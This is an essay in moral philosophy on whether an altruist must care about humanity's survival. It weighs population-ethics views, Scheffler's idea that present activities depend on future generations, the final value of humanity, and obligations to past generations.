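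She can reply that Broome's account of the benefit of survival applies to the child but not to a person who might never exist. Broome defines the benefit of continuing to live as the difference between how good your life will be overall if you go on living and how good it will be if you die now. The child has two possible lives to compare, one long and one short, but a person who might never exist has only one, because never existing isn't a very short life. So the argument from the value of life works only if a good life can make the world better, as well as being good for the person who has it. People who share Narveson's intuition are likely to deny this impersonal view.

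### How neutrality cancels real gains and losses

Broome finds the intuition of neutrality attractive but gives it up. Mogensen restates his argument with two people, Afryea and Beom-seok. Suppose Afryea's life is at level 5 whatever happens, while Beom-seok might not exist, or might exist at level 5 or level 6. If adding Beom-seok at either level left the world exactly as good as it would be without him, the worlds where he is at 5 and at 6 would be equally good. That is absurd, since the world where he is at 6 is better for him and no worse for Afryea.

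So "neutral" has to mean that neither world is better and that they aren't equally good either. Broome illustrates this kind of choice with Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between staying with his mother and leaving to fight with the Free French. The values involved were so different that perhaps neither option was better, yet they weren't equally good.

This removes the absurdity but creates another difficulty:

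| World | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| Afryea alone | 5 | does not exist |
| Unequal pair | 5 | 1 |
| Equal pair | 4 | 4 |

If adding a person is neutral, the unequal pair is not worse than Afryea alone. The equal pair is better than the unequal pair, because the same two people have more welfare, shared more fairly. So the equal pair can't be worse than Afryea alone. Yet the only differences between those two worlds are that Afryea has lost a unit of welfare, which is bad, and Beom-seok has been born, which is supposed to be neutral. The neutral change has cancelled the bad one, which is why Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy".

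Neutrality can cancel good things too. Suppose Afryea's level rises from 5 to 6 and Beom-seok is born at level 1. That ought to be an improvement, since her gain is the only change that isn't neutral. But a world with both of them at level 5 would be better than this one, and neutrality implies that it would not be better than the original world, with Afryea alone at 5. So the world where she gains can't be better than the original either.

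Broome's practical example is climate change. On one estimate he reports, a pessimistic scenario would cause about seven million extra deaths a year by 2100. Climate change will also change how many people are ever born, probably by a large number, since a few extra people now mean a few extra in every later generation. If this change is neutral in the greedy sense, it will probably cancel the badness of the deaths. Climate change would then not be bad, which Broome thinks is absurd.

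The same pattern of argument applies to Parfit's larger war. Suppose there are eight billion people alive now and a trillion to come, and that the levels 20 and 40 are both in the neutral range. The figures are invented:

| History | Level of people alive now | Level of people born later |
|---|---|---|
| War that kills everybody | 30 | nobody is born |
| Peace | 80 | 20 |
| Sacrifice for later generations | 30 | 40 |

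The sacrifice adds only neutral lives to the war, so it is not better than the war. It is better than peace, because the same people exist in both, they have far more total welfare in the sacrifice, and even the worst off do better. If peace were better than the war, the sacrifice would also be better than the war, which it is not. So peace is not better than the war, and an altruist who began by wanting only to help existing people cannot say that killing all eight billion of them would make things worse.

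Neutrality still has defenders. Rabinowicz (2009, *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*) holds that it survives if we interpret it correctly. According to Mogensen, many of Broome's critics reject his assumption that if one change is bad and another is neutral, the two together must be bad. One of them, Frick (2017, *On the survival of humanity*), bases his own explanation of why humanity should survive on humanity's final value, not on adding happy lives. The critics' position seems reasonable for small changes. If Sartre's student learned that the Free French would give him warmer boots, fighting need not become better than staying with his mother. But eight billion deaths are a far larger change, and it is hard to believe that births nobody has any reason to want could cancel them.

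An altruist can avoid this result by counting only the people alive now. Peace is then better than the war, because it is better for all of them and the births of other people can't offset that. But she must then ignore all later generations, including anyone the technician's leaking tank would kill.

Broome suggests a different way to keep part of the intuition. Perhaps the intuition is about our responsibilities, not about what is good. If a couple could make the world better by having a child, they may still do nothing wrong by choosing not to. Possibly the same is true of humanity. An altruist who took this view would think that extinction makes things better or worse through its effect on population, but that we have no duty to consider this effect. She could still care about it.

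### The asymmetry between happy and miserable lives

Almost everyone thinks a couple have a strong reason not to conceive a child if they know it would have a short life of constant pain. But most people think the couple have no comparable reason to conceive a child they know would be happy. Philosophers call this pair of views the procreation asymmetry.

The asymmetry between the happy child and the miserable child is surprisingly hard to derive from a person-affecting view. If never existing can't be worse for the happy child, it seems that it can't be better for the miserable child either. Creating the miserable child is then not worse for him than the alternative, so a strict person-affecting altruist has no objection to it. One common reply is that the miserable child will be there to complain, while the happy child we didn't create never will. This explains the asymmetry quite well,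 but it allows a complaint from someone who would not otherwise have existed. Anyone who allows that complaint will find it difficult to ignore the people whom the Risky Policy kills, who would not otherwise have existed either.

The asymmetry also appears to make extinction desirable. In an argument that Mogensen takes from Nils Holtug, humanity can either keep having children or stop. If it keeps having them, a few of the billions born will surely be miserable. Their misery counts against having children, but the happiness of everyone else doesn't count in favour of it, so it would be better to stop.

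Mogensen thinks this argument fails because it again takes for granted that combining a bad change with a neutral one always makes things worse. People who accept the asymmetry already have to reject that assumption to avoid Broome's objection. In Mogensen's example, the first world contains only Afryea, at welfare level 5. The second also contains Beom-seok and Csaba, both at level 1. By neutrality, the second world is not worse than the first. The third world is the same as the second, except that Beom-seok is at −1 and Csaba is at 5. It is plausibly better than the second, since Csaba gains more than Beom-seok loses. So adding one miserable person and one happy person need not make a world worse.

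But greediness also applies to reasons for humanity to continue. If there is some other good reason, such as the progress of science, the addition of billions of neutral lives could cancel it, even if every one of those lives is worth living. On this view, the altruist is not pushed towards extinction, but she may also be unable to say that survival is better.

### What each view implies about extinction

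The views give different results for Parfit's larger war and for the case in which everyone lives for a thousand years without children:

| View | War that kills everybody | A thousand years each, and no children |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | Far worse than the smaller war, if future lives would be good | Bad, if the lost lives would contain more welfare than the extra centuries |
| Person-affecting, counting only people alive now | Worse than the smaller war by 80 million deaths | Not bad, since it is better for everyone |
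| Wide person-affecting view | Far worse than the smaller war, if future lives would be good | Bad, if creating people would have benefited people more |
| Contractualism | Wrong, because of the deaths and the distress | Not wrong, if it causes nobody any distress |
| Badness in the final generations | Bad for those who die, and for what they leave unfinished | Bad for the last people so far as their projects need successors |

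On the total view, human survival isn't valuable for its own sake. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) defends a closely related position on which the value of humanity's future depends only on the number of future lives and how good they are. It would be better for humanity to die out if all those lives would be miserable, and to continue if they would all be barely worth living. Fanciullo then imagines changing the first kind of future into the second, one life at a time, and survival becomes better than extinction as soon as there is more good than bad.

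The position is clear, but many altruists will dislike its other consequences. The best known, which Handfield mentions in *A good exit*, is what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Theories such as the total view imply that for any moderately large population of excellent lives, there is a better, much larger population of barely good lives.

A wide person-affecting view is closer to the ordinary idea of altruism. On this view, we can benefit someone by causing her to exist with a good life, even though it would not have been worse for her if we hadn't. Extinction doesn't harm the people who never exist, but if humanity continues, a great many people receive the benefit of a good life. Anyone who accepts this can say that she wants humanity to survive for people's sake. But she also has to accept that creating someone can help that person, which Narveson's distinction was supposed to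 rule out.

Contractualism starts from complaints that individuals could make. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four possible reasons why causing extinction might be wrong:

- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
- It would mean the loss of rational life and civilization.
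- It would cause existing people pain or death.
- It would cause various kinds of psychological trauma.

In "What's Wrong with Human Extinction?", Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that a contractualist can admit only pain or death and psychological trauma as reasons why extinction would be wrong. Someone who is never born can't reject a principle, and civilization can't either, because it isn't a person. On this account, a war that ended humanity would terribly wrong the people alive at the time. But if everyone painlessly gave up having children and nobody minded, nobody would have grounds for complaint.

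In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) object that Finneron-Burns and Frick both assume that merely possible people have no claim to be brought into existence, and that neither theory requires this assumption. They may be right about the theories, but such a claim would be very unusual, because if we ignored it, no one who ever existed would have been denied what they were owed. Possible children would also seem to have a claim against every couple who use contraception, even if the couple's own interests usually outweighed it.

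Handfield thinks extinction is bad mainly for the last few generations. He sets aside the suffering that the end might involve, because it gives us a reason to spare people a horrible death but not to make the species last longer. He also sets aside the benefit the last person alive might get from a longer life, since she would benefit just as much if she weren't the last. He points instead to the many things people work for that need successors, such as movements, institutions and lines of research. These end prematurely if no one carries them on, and Handfield thinks this makes the lives of the people who worked on them go less well.

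He expresses the idea in a simple formula:

wᵢ(n) = pᵢ + sᵢ(n)

Here wᵢ(n) is the wellbeing of generation i when there are n generations in all. The private goods pᵢ are those the generation produces and enjoys by itself, and the shared goods sᵢ(n) are those it gets from later generations continuing its projects. Suppose every generation has private goods worth 10, and gets another 3 if it has a successor. With three generations, the wellbeing levels are 13, 13 and 10. With four, they are 13, 13, 13 and 10. The third generation gains 3 by having a successor. Being last doesn't make the fourth worse off, because it would not otherwise have existed.

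So each generation that would be the last has a reason to postpone the end, even though humanity must end eventually. That reason doesn't depend on postponement benefiting the people it brings into existence. It is also limited in time. If our projects need successors for only a few centuries, extinction in the year 12,000 harms us little, though it considerably harms the people alive shortly before it. Handfield calls these reasons partial because they are strongest for the people whose projects are at stake. He adds that an impartial observer with even minimal benevolence would want those projects to flourish too. The aid worker can therefore count extinction as a loss to the people alive at the time, in addition to their deaths, without counting anyone who is never born.

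Handfield's reasons can also conflict with concern for later people. If life were about to become unrelentingly grim for every future generation, we might still want successors for our own sake, even though it would be better overall if they never existed. He expects such a conflict eventually, because the Sun and other stars won't support life forever.

### Which altruists must care about survival

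If an altruist thinks the world is better for containing people with good lives, and expects future lives to be good, she can't be indifferent to whether humanity lasts. Her altruism already includes the people who would exist. The same is true if she accepts the wide view and thinks creating a person can benefit that person. She might still think she has no duty to prevent extinction, or that she can't do much about it, but to be consistent, she must see something bad in the loss of those lives.

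Other altruists need not care about survival in this way. A host can want her guests to eat well without wanting more guests. She would be horrified to learn that she had served them spoiled fish, but she wouldn't have failed anyone if nobody came to dinner. Similarly, an altruist can support the Safe Policy for the sake of whoever lives in the year 12,000 without wanting more people to live then.

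This attitude is coherent in the simplest case, where she ranks a world of happy people above a world of less happy people but holds that neither is better or worse than an empty world. Broome grants that his second interpretation of neutrality can account for a case like this. Difficulties arise when she combines it with gains and losses to people who exist anyway. She must then accept greediness, restrict her concern to people alive now, or say that her neutrality is about what we are responsible for and not about what is good. Each option has drawbacks, and those of greediness are especially serious, but none makes her concern for others insincere or contradictory.

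An altruist who counts only existing people will still want to prevent a nuclear war, but her priorities may differ from Parfit's. Suppose she can pay for either a treaty that would prevent a war that would kill 99 per cent of people, or a refuge that would let 1 per cent survive a war that would otherwise kill everybody. If both wars are equally likely and both projects would certainly work, the treaty saves 7.92 billion people now alive and the refuge saves 80 million. She would choose the treaty. An altruist who also counts the people who would descend from those 80 million might well choose the refuge.

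## Caring about the future because of what we already value

The scholar from the first section wants mathematics and the novel to outlast him, and debates about the value of adding happy people don't help him explain why. Scheffler thinks most of us are more like the scholar than we realise. He thinks we already care whether humanity lasts, and that we would notice how much if we believed it was about to end.

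### Two ways for the world to end

In *The Afterlife*, the lectures behind his book *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asks us to imagine living a normal lifespan knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. By "the afterlife" he means only that other people go on living after we die.

Few of us would say that the asteroid didn't matter because we wouldn't be there to see it. Scheffler infers that we care about more than our own experiences. He also doubts that many people would weigh love and friendship against torture and genocide to decide whether the end of the world was bad. He concludes that our concern isn't simply a wish for the best outcome, though he admits that someone could say we had just assumed the result without doing the weighing.

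Many projects would lose their point if humanity ended soon after our own deaths. A cancer researcher may carry on even though she expects to die before anyone finds a cure, but she might well stop if she learned that everyone else would die a month after her.

The asteroid also kills everyone you love who outlives you, which is horrible enough to hide any other reaction. Scheffler's second scenario, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, leaves those deaths out. Humans have become infertile and nobody has had a baby for more than twenty-five years, but everyone alive can live a normal lifespan. If this prospect still dismays us, we can't be reacting to early deaths or mourning any particular person.

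James's characters lose interest in almost everything, even sex, which the government tries to encourage by opening pornography shops. Scheffler doesn't rely on every detail of the novel, but his "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to take part in them and become emotionally detached from them. He expects that relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever and that friendship would probably remain important. The aid worker might therefore cope better than the scholar, because the last children in malarial regions would still need bed nets.

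Scheffler then compares the infertile world with our own. Everyone now alive will die fairly soon, and we don't treat this as a crisis. In the infertile world the same people die at the same ages, but nobody replaces them, and we would regard that as a catastrophe. He concludes that the existence of future strangers matters more to us in one important respect than our own survival, or even that of the people we love: we can go on finding our activities worthwhile when we know we will die, but we could not, or not nearly so well, if we knew humanity would die out.

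This claim is about dependence, not about whether people work harder for future generations than for themselves. Scheffler does think we would sometimes put humanity first. He would choose without hesitation to die sooner and have humanity survive rather than live longer as the only person on Earth. But he warns against treating this choice as a sign of hidden altruism.

The infertile world differs from ours in other ways. Its youngest people will have nobody to look after them in old age, so they have a selfish reason to dread the future. Scheffler replies that they would dread it even if robots could care for them. They have also lost a future they once expected, but he thinks people who grew up knowing they were the last generation would lack confidence in their activities from the start.

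Both replies are guesses, as Scheffler more or less says, and the fiction gives him limited support. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, points out that James's society breaks down partly because people hoard goods for their old age. In Alfonso Cuarón's film version, a baby is born at the end, and the factions keep fighting. Hiller also cites the philosopher Susan Wolf, who thinks we could still find value in our present lives if we learned there would be no more generations.

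Even if the conjecture is right about how people would feel, their feelings might be mistaken. To address this, Scheffler imagines a drug that would make people in the infertile world believe, falsely, that humanity had a future. They would feel better, but most of us wouldn't think the drug had made their work worthwhile again. We seem to assume that the value of our activities depends on people actually living after us. That assumption is plausible for cancer research. Scheffler is less sure about a historian who gives up his planned research on Bulgarian military history, since the research might be worth as much as ever.

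### Whether the comparison with our own deaths is fair

Hiller thinks the argument that future people matter more to us than our own survival is a fallacy. In the infertile world we lose later generations, but we are also going to die ourselves, so our horror might be a reaction to the combination. He illustrates this with invented values for different worlds, and leaves one of the four possibilities open:

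| | There are later generations | There are no later generations |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive live on indefinitely | 11,000 | ? |
| People now alive die at about 80 | 10,000 | 100 |

Our deaths make the outcome worse by only 1,000 if later generations exist either way, whereas losing later generations makes it worse by 9,900 if we are going to die anyway. Later generations therefore seem to matter far more to us than our own survival.

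Hiller compares this to a trek across a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Either kind of fruit will keep the traveller alive. If the apples go bad first, he loses little, and if the oranges then go bad, he dies. He would be silly to conclude that oranges are worth more than apples, because he would have concluded the opposite if the oranges had gone bad first. In the same way, the missing figure in the table could be 10,500, in which case we would rather live on without successors than die and have them. Hiller suspects that many people would choose this. The choice resembles Parfit's case in which everyone gets a thousand years and no children, although Parfit's people do eventually die.

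Someone might reply that apples and oranges are replaceable because they are only means to survival, whereas we value people for their own sake. Hiller answers that future people seem more replaceable than we are. If our decision leads to a different but equally happy set of people being born, hardly anyone considers this a tragedy.

Hiller's criticism of the comparison is sound, but it does less to undermine the claim that we have strong reasons to care about the future. We can't live indefinitely, so we are like a traveller whose apples have already gone bad and who therefore has strong reason to look after his oranges. Hiller considers a reply of this kind and objects that our concern for future people might then not be one of our deepest values. That may be true, and if we want successors partly as a substitute for our own survival, altruism explains little of that wish.

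### Interest, love and valuation

In *Why worry about future generations?*, Scheffler divides our attachment-based reasons for caring about future generations into reasons of interest, love, valuation and reciprocity. In *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Meijers and Wolters (2020) review the four and note that he presents them as mainly non-moral. Such reasons could therefore motivate someone who feels no duty to later generations.

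Reasons of interest are close to Handfield's, since they come from the benefit we get from taking part in things that outlast us. A mathematician working on a problem that may take another two centuries to solve has an interest in the survival of people who could finish the work, but she needn't care whether their lives go well, provided they can do mathematics. The cancer researcher's project, by contrast, has a point only if it matters whether later patients suffer. Whether a reason of interest involves concern for welfare therefore depends on the project.

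These reasons may also be weaker than they look. If the mathematician learned that humanity was about to end, she could take up gardening or spend more time with her friends, and her life might go just as well. She could still regret the end of mathematics, but her regret would then have little to do with her own interests.

Reasons of love come from an attachment to humanity itself. Scheffler thinks many of us love humanity in something like the way we love a person, so the thought of its destruction distresses us. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, also puts more weight on attachment to humanity than on what we contribute to it. This seems right about the mathematician, since someone who had never contributed anything to mathematics could be just as upset if it ended.

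Wallace argues in the journal *Inquiry* that love of humanity differs from large-scale altruism, even though loving a person normally includes wanting her life to go well. On his account, the humanity we love is a biological species with a history, which has sustained a complex set of cultural and personal meanings. If we love humanity in this sense, we will care about future generations, but our love doesn't give us reasons to be directly concerned about the fate of individual future people. Similarly, a football supporter wants his club to have good players in fifty years' time. He may also hope that those players enjoy themselves, but his love of the club doesn't require him to.

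Wallace also describes how the two concerns could conflict. Social conditions that met most people's basic needs might be bad for genuine cultural achievement, a possibility that worried Nietzsche. An altruist would have a strong reason to welcome those conditions, while someone who loved humanity for its achievements might not. So reasons of love don't depend on concern for anyone's welfare, although most people who love humanity probably have that concern too.

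Reasons of valuation are closest to the scholar's own. Scheffler thinks that when we value something, we believe it is valuable, become emotionally vulnerable to what happens to it, and normally see reasons to preserve it. His examples of what would vanish with humanity include beautiful singing, graceful dancing, hilarious jokes and gestures of kindness. Someone who values singing has a reason to want there to be singers, even if she doesn't care how their lives go. Kindness is more complicated because being kind involves caring about another person's welfare. But a person could value kindness as a practice, much as the *Ulysses* reader values the novel, though this has the odd implication that she would need some people to keep needing help.

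### Reciprocity with people who don't exist yet

Later generations depend on us for a habitable planet. Scheffler thinks we depend on them too, because many of our activities would be worth less without them and because the prospect of their never existing would distress us. He expects people who care about reciprocity to be moved by this mutual dependence. Meijers and Wolters find it hard to see exactly how it produces a non-moral reason to care about later generations, and wonder whether people who respond to ordinary reciprocity do so partly for moral reasons.

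The traditional objection is that future people can't do anything for us, or retaliate if we take what we like from them. Corvino (2022), in *Why we need future generations*, replies that the unborn already benefit us economically. The Channel Tunnel cost £9.5 billion, mostly borrowed, and employed more than 15,000 workers between 1988 and 1994. Its company didn't pay a dividend until 2009, and some of the passengers whose fares helped repay the debt hadn't been born when the work began. If investors in the 1980s had expected no more births, they would have had much less reason to lend the money, and the workers might have had no jobs.

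Corvino thinks this economic dependence is more important than the dependence Scheffler describes. He imagines that aliens secretly infect everyone with a virus that causes infertility. They tell only a cancer researcher, and threaten to kill her if she reveals it within a year. Her research will now never cure anyone, but she still has her salary, her reputation and the pleasure of solving hard problems, so Corvino thinks she may well carry on. Once the secret gets out, investors stop funding her, other people see her work as a waste of money, and she gives up.

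The example shows that people have several motives for working on long projects, but it also raises a difficulty for Corvino. During the secret year nobody is going to be born, yet the researcher still gets paid because investors *believe* there will be future customers. This belief is just as useful to her when it is false. He could reply that the belief is normally reasonable only because such people really will exist. But farmers also rely on a reasonable belief that the sun will rise, and this doesn't put them in debt to the sun.

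Scheffler's version avoids this difficulty. If he is right about the drug, the value of our work depends on whether later people actually exist, so they do make a difference to us. It is still strange to call this reciprocity, since they do nothing for our sake and can't withhold the benefit if we treat them badly. Our reason to care about them seems to be self-interest with a sense of fairness added.

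Neither version requires concern for welfare. In Corvino's version, if we were rational and took no interest in one another's welfare, we would leave the unborn just enough to continue the projects we have started, and only while we gained more from doing so than we gave up. An altruist would want to leave them more if she could do so with little sacrifice.

### Greaves's objection

Greaves, whose review of the 2018 book Hiller cites, doubts that Scheffler has found an alternative to the usual concern for future people's welfare. Her objection takes the form of a dilemma, with three possible readings of his reasons:

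1. They are prudential, which means that we should protect future generations because our own lives will go better if we do.
2. They aren't really reasons, and merely describe the fact that we care.
3. They are moral reasons of the familiar kind, which rest on how much better the world will be if future people exist and flourish.

The first reading would make Scheffler's reasons independent of altruism, but Greaves thinks it would be rather grotesque to give those reasons much weight. The happiness of quadrillions of people may be at stake, and we would be protecting them to feel better about our own lives.

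Scheffler rejects this reading. He denies that future people matter to us only because we have an interest in their survival, and replies that we have that interest partly because they already matter to us. As Meijers and Wolters explain, we would hardly put so much of our lives into projects that outlast us if we didn't already care what happened afterwards.

Greaves finds the reply obscure, and thinks it leaves reasons of interest with no independent role. She has a point. A father may have an interest in his daughter's success because it would make him proud, but he would be proud only because he already loves her, so his pride can't be what makes her success matter to him in the first place. If Scheffler's reasons of interest work in the same way, they depend on love and valuation, and his case that concern for the future is independent of altruism has to rest on those.

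Greaves thinks love and valuation fall under the second reading. She argues that Scheffler hasn't explained why we should worry about future generations if he has only replaced that question with another, such as why we should love humanity or want beautiful singing to continue.

The claim that we have reasons to preserve what we value seems to do more than describe our feelings. In lectures at Oxford in 2015, Scheffler used the example of a woman with an antique rug that has been in her family for generations. She has reasons to look after it that she doesn't have to look after other people's rugs, even if theirs are just as good. Her attachment gives her these reasons, but only if the rug is worth being attached to. If it were worthless and riddled with moths, she might love it just as much and still have little reason to keep it.

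This view leaves open whether humanity is worth loving. Meijers and Wolters aren't certain that anyone can answer this without appealing to moral commitments. Greaves would answer with the third reading. On her account, we love humanity because future people matter, and we value singing and friendship because they would make those people's lives good, as they have ours.

Many people could accept that account of their own attachments, but the *Ulysses* scholar couldn't, because he thinks the novel is worth reading whether or not it improves anyone's life. If he is right that excellence has value apart from welfare, his reason to want readers in the year 12,000 isn't a moral reason of the familiar kind. If only welfare has value, Greaves is right and the scholar has misunderstood his own devotion. Her dilemma therefore depends on the second view, which the scholar would reject. He could also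 appeal to a value that humanity has apart from anyone's attachment to it, which the next section discusses.

### How much independence from altruism survives

Scheffler wants the chain of generations to continue "under conditions conducive to human flourishing", and the word "flourishing" seems to reintroduce welfare. Meijers and Wolters argue that he relies on a ranking of outcomes after all, since he apparently thinks a world in which people go on flourishing is better than one in which they don't.

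Some concern for flourishing could come from attachments alone. The mathematician needs successors who are healthy, educated and not constantly looking for food. But she needs these things in the way a farmer needs a healthy plough horse, and her attachment gives her no reason to care about misery that doesn't interfere with the work. Suppose the people of the year 3000 write magnificent music and hate their lives. If Scheffler thinks something has gone badly wrong, valuing music doesn't explain why. He could say that someone who loves humanity wants its members to be happy, but on Wallace's account love of humanity doesn't directly give us that concern.

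The scholar can therefore consistently want the future to contain great music without caring whether its composers are happy. Scheffler's own position is less independent of concern for welfare, since he grants that beneficence has a role alongside our attachments. These attachments can support a concern for humanity's survival without impartial altruism, but his hope that future people will flourish probably also draws on concern for their welfare.

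Attachments also differ from altruism in how much the number of future people matters. For a total utilitarian, a future with 10¹⁶ people is a million times as important as one with 10¹⁰, if their lives are equally good. Someone who loves singing wants it to continue and may want a lot of it, but she is unlikely to care a million times as much about the larger future. Meijers and Wolters suggest that Scheffler's view may imply indifference to how many people there are, as long as they flourish. An attachment-based reason can therefore justify a serious effort to prevent extinction without implying the enormous estimates of future value that strong longtermism relies on.

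Meijers and Wolters think reasons of this kind may even be relatively trivial. They imagine someone who explains why we have non-moral reasons, rooted in our own values, to prevent global poverty. He might be right, but his reasons would look minor beside the fact that poverty is terrible for the poor. This comparison is less damaging in the case of extinction, because the poor obviously have a claim on our help, whereas there is serious disagreement, discussed in the previous section, about whether people who never exist have any claim at all. Meijers and Wolters themselves count it in Scheffler's favour that his reasons don't depend on solving the puzzles of population ethics.

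They also suggest how the reasons could become moral ones. If people alive today need humanity to have a future in order to live worthwhile lives, and justice requires us to protect their ability to live such lives, then we owe it to *them* to look after later generations. The aid worker could accept this even if she thinks the unborn have no claim on her, because she would be protecting the future for the sake of people alive today, including the scholar.

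### How far ahead these reasons reach

In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, the young Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. His doctor assures him that this won't happen for billions of years. If Scheffler is right that the end of humanity would undermine our activities, it isn't obvious why a long delay should matter so much.

Scheffler takes it as a fact that our equanimity depends on how long humanity survives after our deaths. We seem to need it to survive for a healthy and indefinitely long period, but not for ever. He isn't sure we have a reason for this attitude. He guesses that we don't know how to think about billions of years when deciding what matters in our daily lives.

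Hiller mentions that the philosopher Mark Johnston compares Scheffler's argument to a Ponzi scheme, in which earlier investors get paid only while new ones keep joining. In an extreme version of the argument, each generation's activities would have value only because the next generation's did. Since humanity will end some day, the last generation's activities would have no value, so neither would those of the generation before it, and so on back to ours.

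Scheffler avoids this result because he allows that some things matter whether or not anyone comes after us. But if our activities have some value of their own, the distant future may make little difference to their total value. Suppose, for illustration, that a generation's activities are worth 10 in themselves, plus half of whatever the next generation's activities are worth. The last generation's activities are then worth 10, those of the generation before it 15, and those of the generation before that 17.5. If ours is the first of ten generations, spanning about three centuries, our activities are worth 19.98. A million more generations would add about 0.02.

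A weaker discount than a half would make the effect reach further, but it would still fade, as do Corvino's economic reasons. He imagines astronomers discovering that the Sun will explode in 2100. A person considering a bond in 2040 would worry that nobody would want it in 2070, so even people who would die long before the explosion might invest less. But this effect has to pass back through the generations in between, and it is hard to believe that an explosion in the year 12,000 would affect bond prices now. Interest and reciprocity therefore give us reasons to want the next few centuries to go well, but very little reason to care about anything later.

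Love and valuation have no such limit. A person who loves humanity can want it to exist in a million years, just as the scholar can want someone to be doing mathematics then. But the things they love may no longer exist by then. Scheffler thinks it matters to us that human beings survive, even though their values will change in ways we can't predict and might not welcome. If a new species of nonhuman person replaced us, he thinks we might find some consolation in that, depending on what the species was like and how its history related to ours, but he doubts we would think it just as good as human survival.

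Gradual change could eventually leave us with successors almost as unfamiliar as a new species. Mathematics might survive such change better than the novel, and the novel better than any particular nation or religion. Riedener's "schmusic" concerts, with their moving magnets, might give a music lover no reason to care about the people who attend them. An altruist who wants people in a million years to be free from pain doesn't face this difficulty, because they don't need to share her tastes.

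## The value of humanity itself and obligations to the past

The scholar's love of mathematics gives him a reason to want humanity to last, but it gives no reason to a neighbour who has never cared about mathematics, novels or the human species. To persuade the neighbour, the scholar would have to show that humanity is worth preserving whatever anyone feels about it. Some philosophers think it is, because humanity has a value of its own. Others think we owe it to the dead to ensure that humanity survives. Both groups want an argument that doesn't depend on adding up the happiness of future people.

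### Sustaining humanity without multiplying people

If vandals blew up the Great Sphinx of Giza, most of us would think the world had lost something, even if no tourist ever missed it. The Sphinx has final value. Frick argues that humanity has it too:

1. Great works of art, wonders of nature and cultures are valuable for their own sake.
2. Humanity is also valuable for its own sake.
3. Anyone who responds properly to the value of such a thing will be disposed to keep it in existence.
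4. So we have a moral reason to make sure that humanity survives.

In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns quotes his list of the capacities that make humanity special. It includes complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, a sense of history, and the ability to produce and appreciate art, music and science. Happiness isn't among the capacities she quotes.

The third step separates Frick from the total view. Someone who loves the Sphinx wants people to protect it, but she doesn't want a second Sphinx. Similarly, Frick thinks we can respond to humanity's value by sustaining humanity, without trying to increase the number of people. He can therefore accept that making happy people is neutral and still think extinction would be a terrible loss.

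Compare three possible futures in which everyone's life is equally good:

| Lives per century | How long humanity lasts | Total lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10 million years | 10¹⁴ |
| 100 billion | 10 million years | 10¹⁶ |
| 100 billion | 100,000 years | 10¹⁴ |

Humanity could last 10 million years with a billion people per century, 10 million years with a hundred billion per century, or 100,000 years with a hundred billion per century. The first and third futures contain 10¹⁴ lives each, and the second contains 10¹⁶. A total utilitarian thinks the second is a hundred times as good as either of the others, and has no preference between those two. Frick may be equally satisfied with the first and second, but he would be less satisfied if humanity lasted only 100,000 years, however many people lived in each century.

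Finneron-Burns points out that a species isn't much like a monument, because the Sphinx can stand for another thousand years without anyone making more Sphinxes, whereas humans die and the species needs new ones to survive. If respecting the value of humans never requires us to create more of them, we could respect it fully while the species died out. Frick has told her that he doesn't intend this conclusion. She thinks humanity is more like a forest, which we can't keep without planting new trees, though we needn't plant other forests.

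The comparison with a forest seems to rescue Frick's argument, but it leaves open how many people must survive to preserve humanity's value. Finneron-Burns imagines a catastrophe that leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but can't rebuild the population. The species has survived, but few people who worry about extinction would find this reassuring. Frick presumably needs enough people to sustain science, art and a shared history, but his argument gives us no reason to want more than that.

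### Keeping what we already have

If humanity's capacities make it valuable, a species with greater capacities might be more valuable still. Someone might then ask why we shouldn't let it replace us. The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) offers one answer in *Rescuing conservatism*, where he describes and begins to defend a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when we could replace them with something more valuable.

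Cohen distinguishes two ways of valuing a thing for more than the amount or type of value in it. A widow who keeps her husband's violin values it because of its connection to her. A curator who refuses to swap a Vermeer for a slightly better one values it as that particular painting, though she may have no personal connection to it. Cohen also thinks we must accept some things as given and not try to shape everything to our wishes.

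The widow's attitude is close to the attachments Scheffler describes, but the curator's is more useful here. Applied to humanity, it gives us a reason not to replace our species with a happier or more gifted one, at least when the gain is small. A total utilitarian would have to approve of the replacement if it increased total welfare.

A sceptic might reply that the curator is simply attached to her painting. Few of us would exchange our friends for strangers who would make better friends, but perhaps this shows only that love biases us. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, compares three explanations of why we should sometimes preserve a thing we could replace with something at least as good. He raises problems for two of them and suggests that what he calls object-affecting conservatism can solve these problems. The name recalls person-affecting views. A parallel claim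 about extinction would be that it is bad for humanity, even if it isn't bad for the people who are never born. But it is hard to say what could be bad for a species, apart from what is bad for its members.

### Debts to people who are dead

Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician and writer, described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. Dees defends this idea in *A Partnership for the Ages* and thinks it obliges us both to leave a decent world for people who come later and to respect the legacy of people who came before. The first obligation is ordinary concern for future people's welfare. The second is different because we owe it to people who are dead, and we can't make their lives more pleasant.

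In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord uses Burke's idea to argue that extinction would betray the roughly hundred billion people who lived before us. Each generation improved what it had inherited and handed it on, partly because it expected others to continue the work. If we let humanity die out, we would be the first generation not to hand it on.

Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that extinction would wrong our forebears even if everybody alive agreed to it. A contractualist who considers only the living can find no one with a complaint in that case. But our forebears gave up life, limb and livelihood for posterity, and Kaczmarek and Beard argue that extinction would wrong them by making their sacrifices less worthwhile. They hold that people who make a sacrifice for others entrust those others with a duty to get as much value from it as possible.

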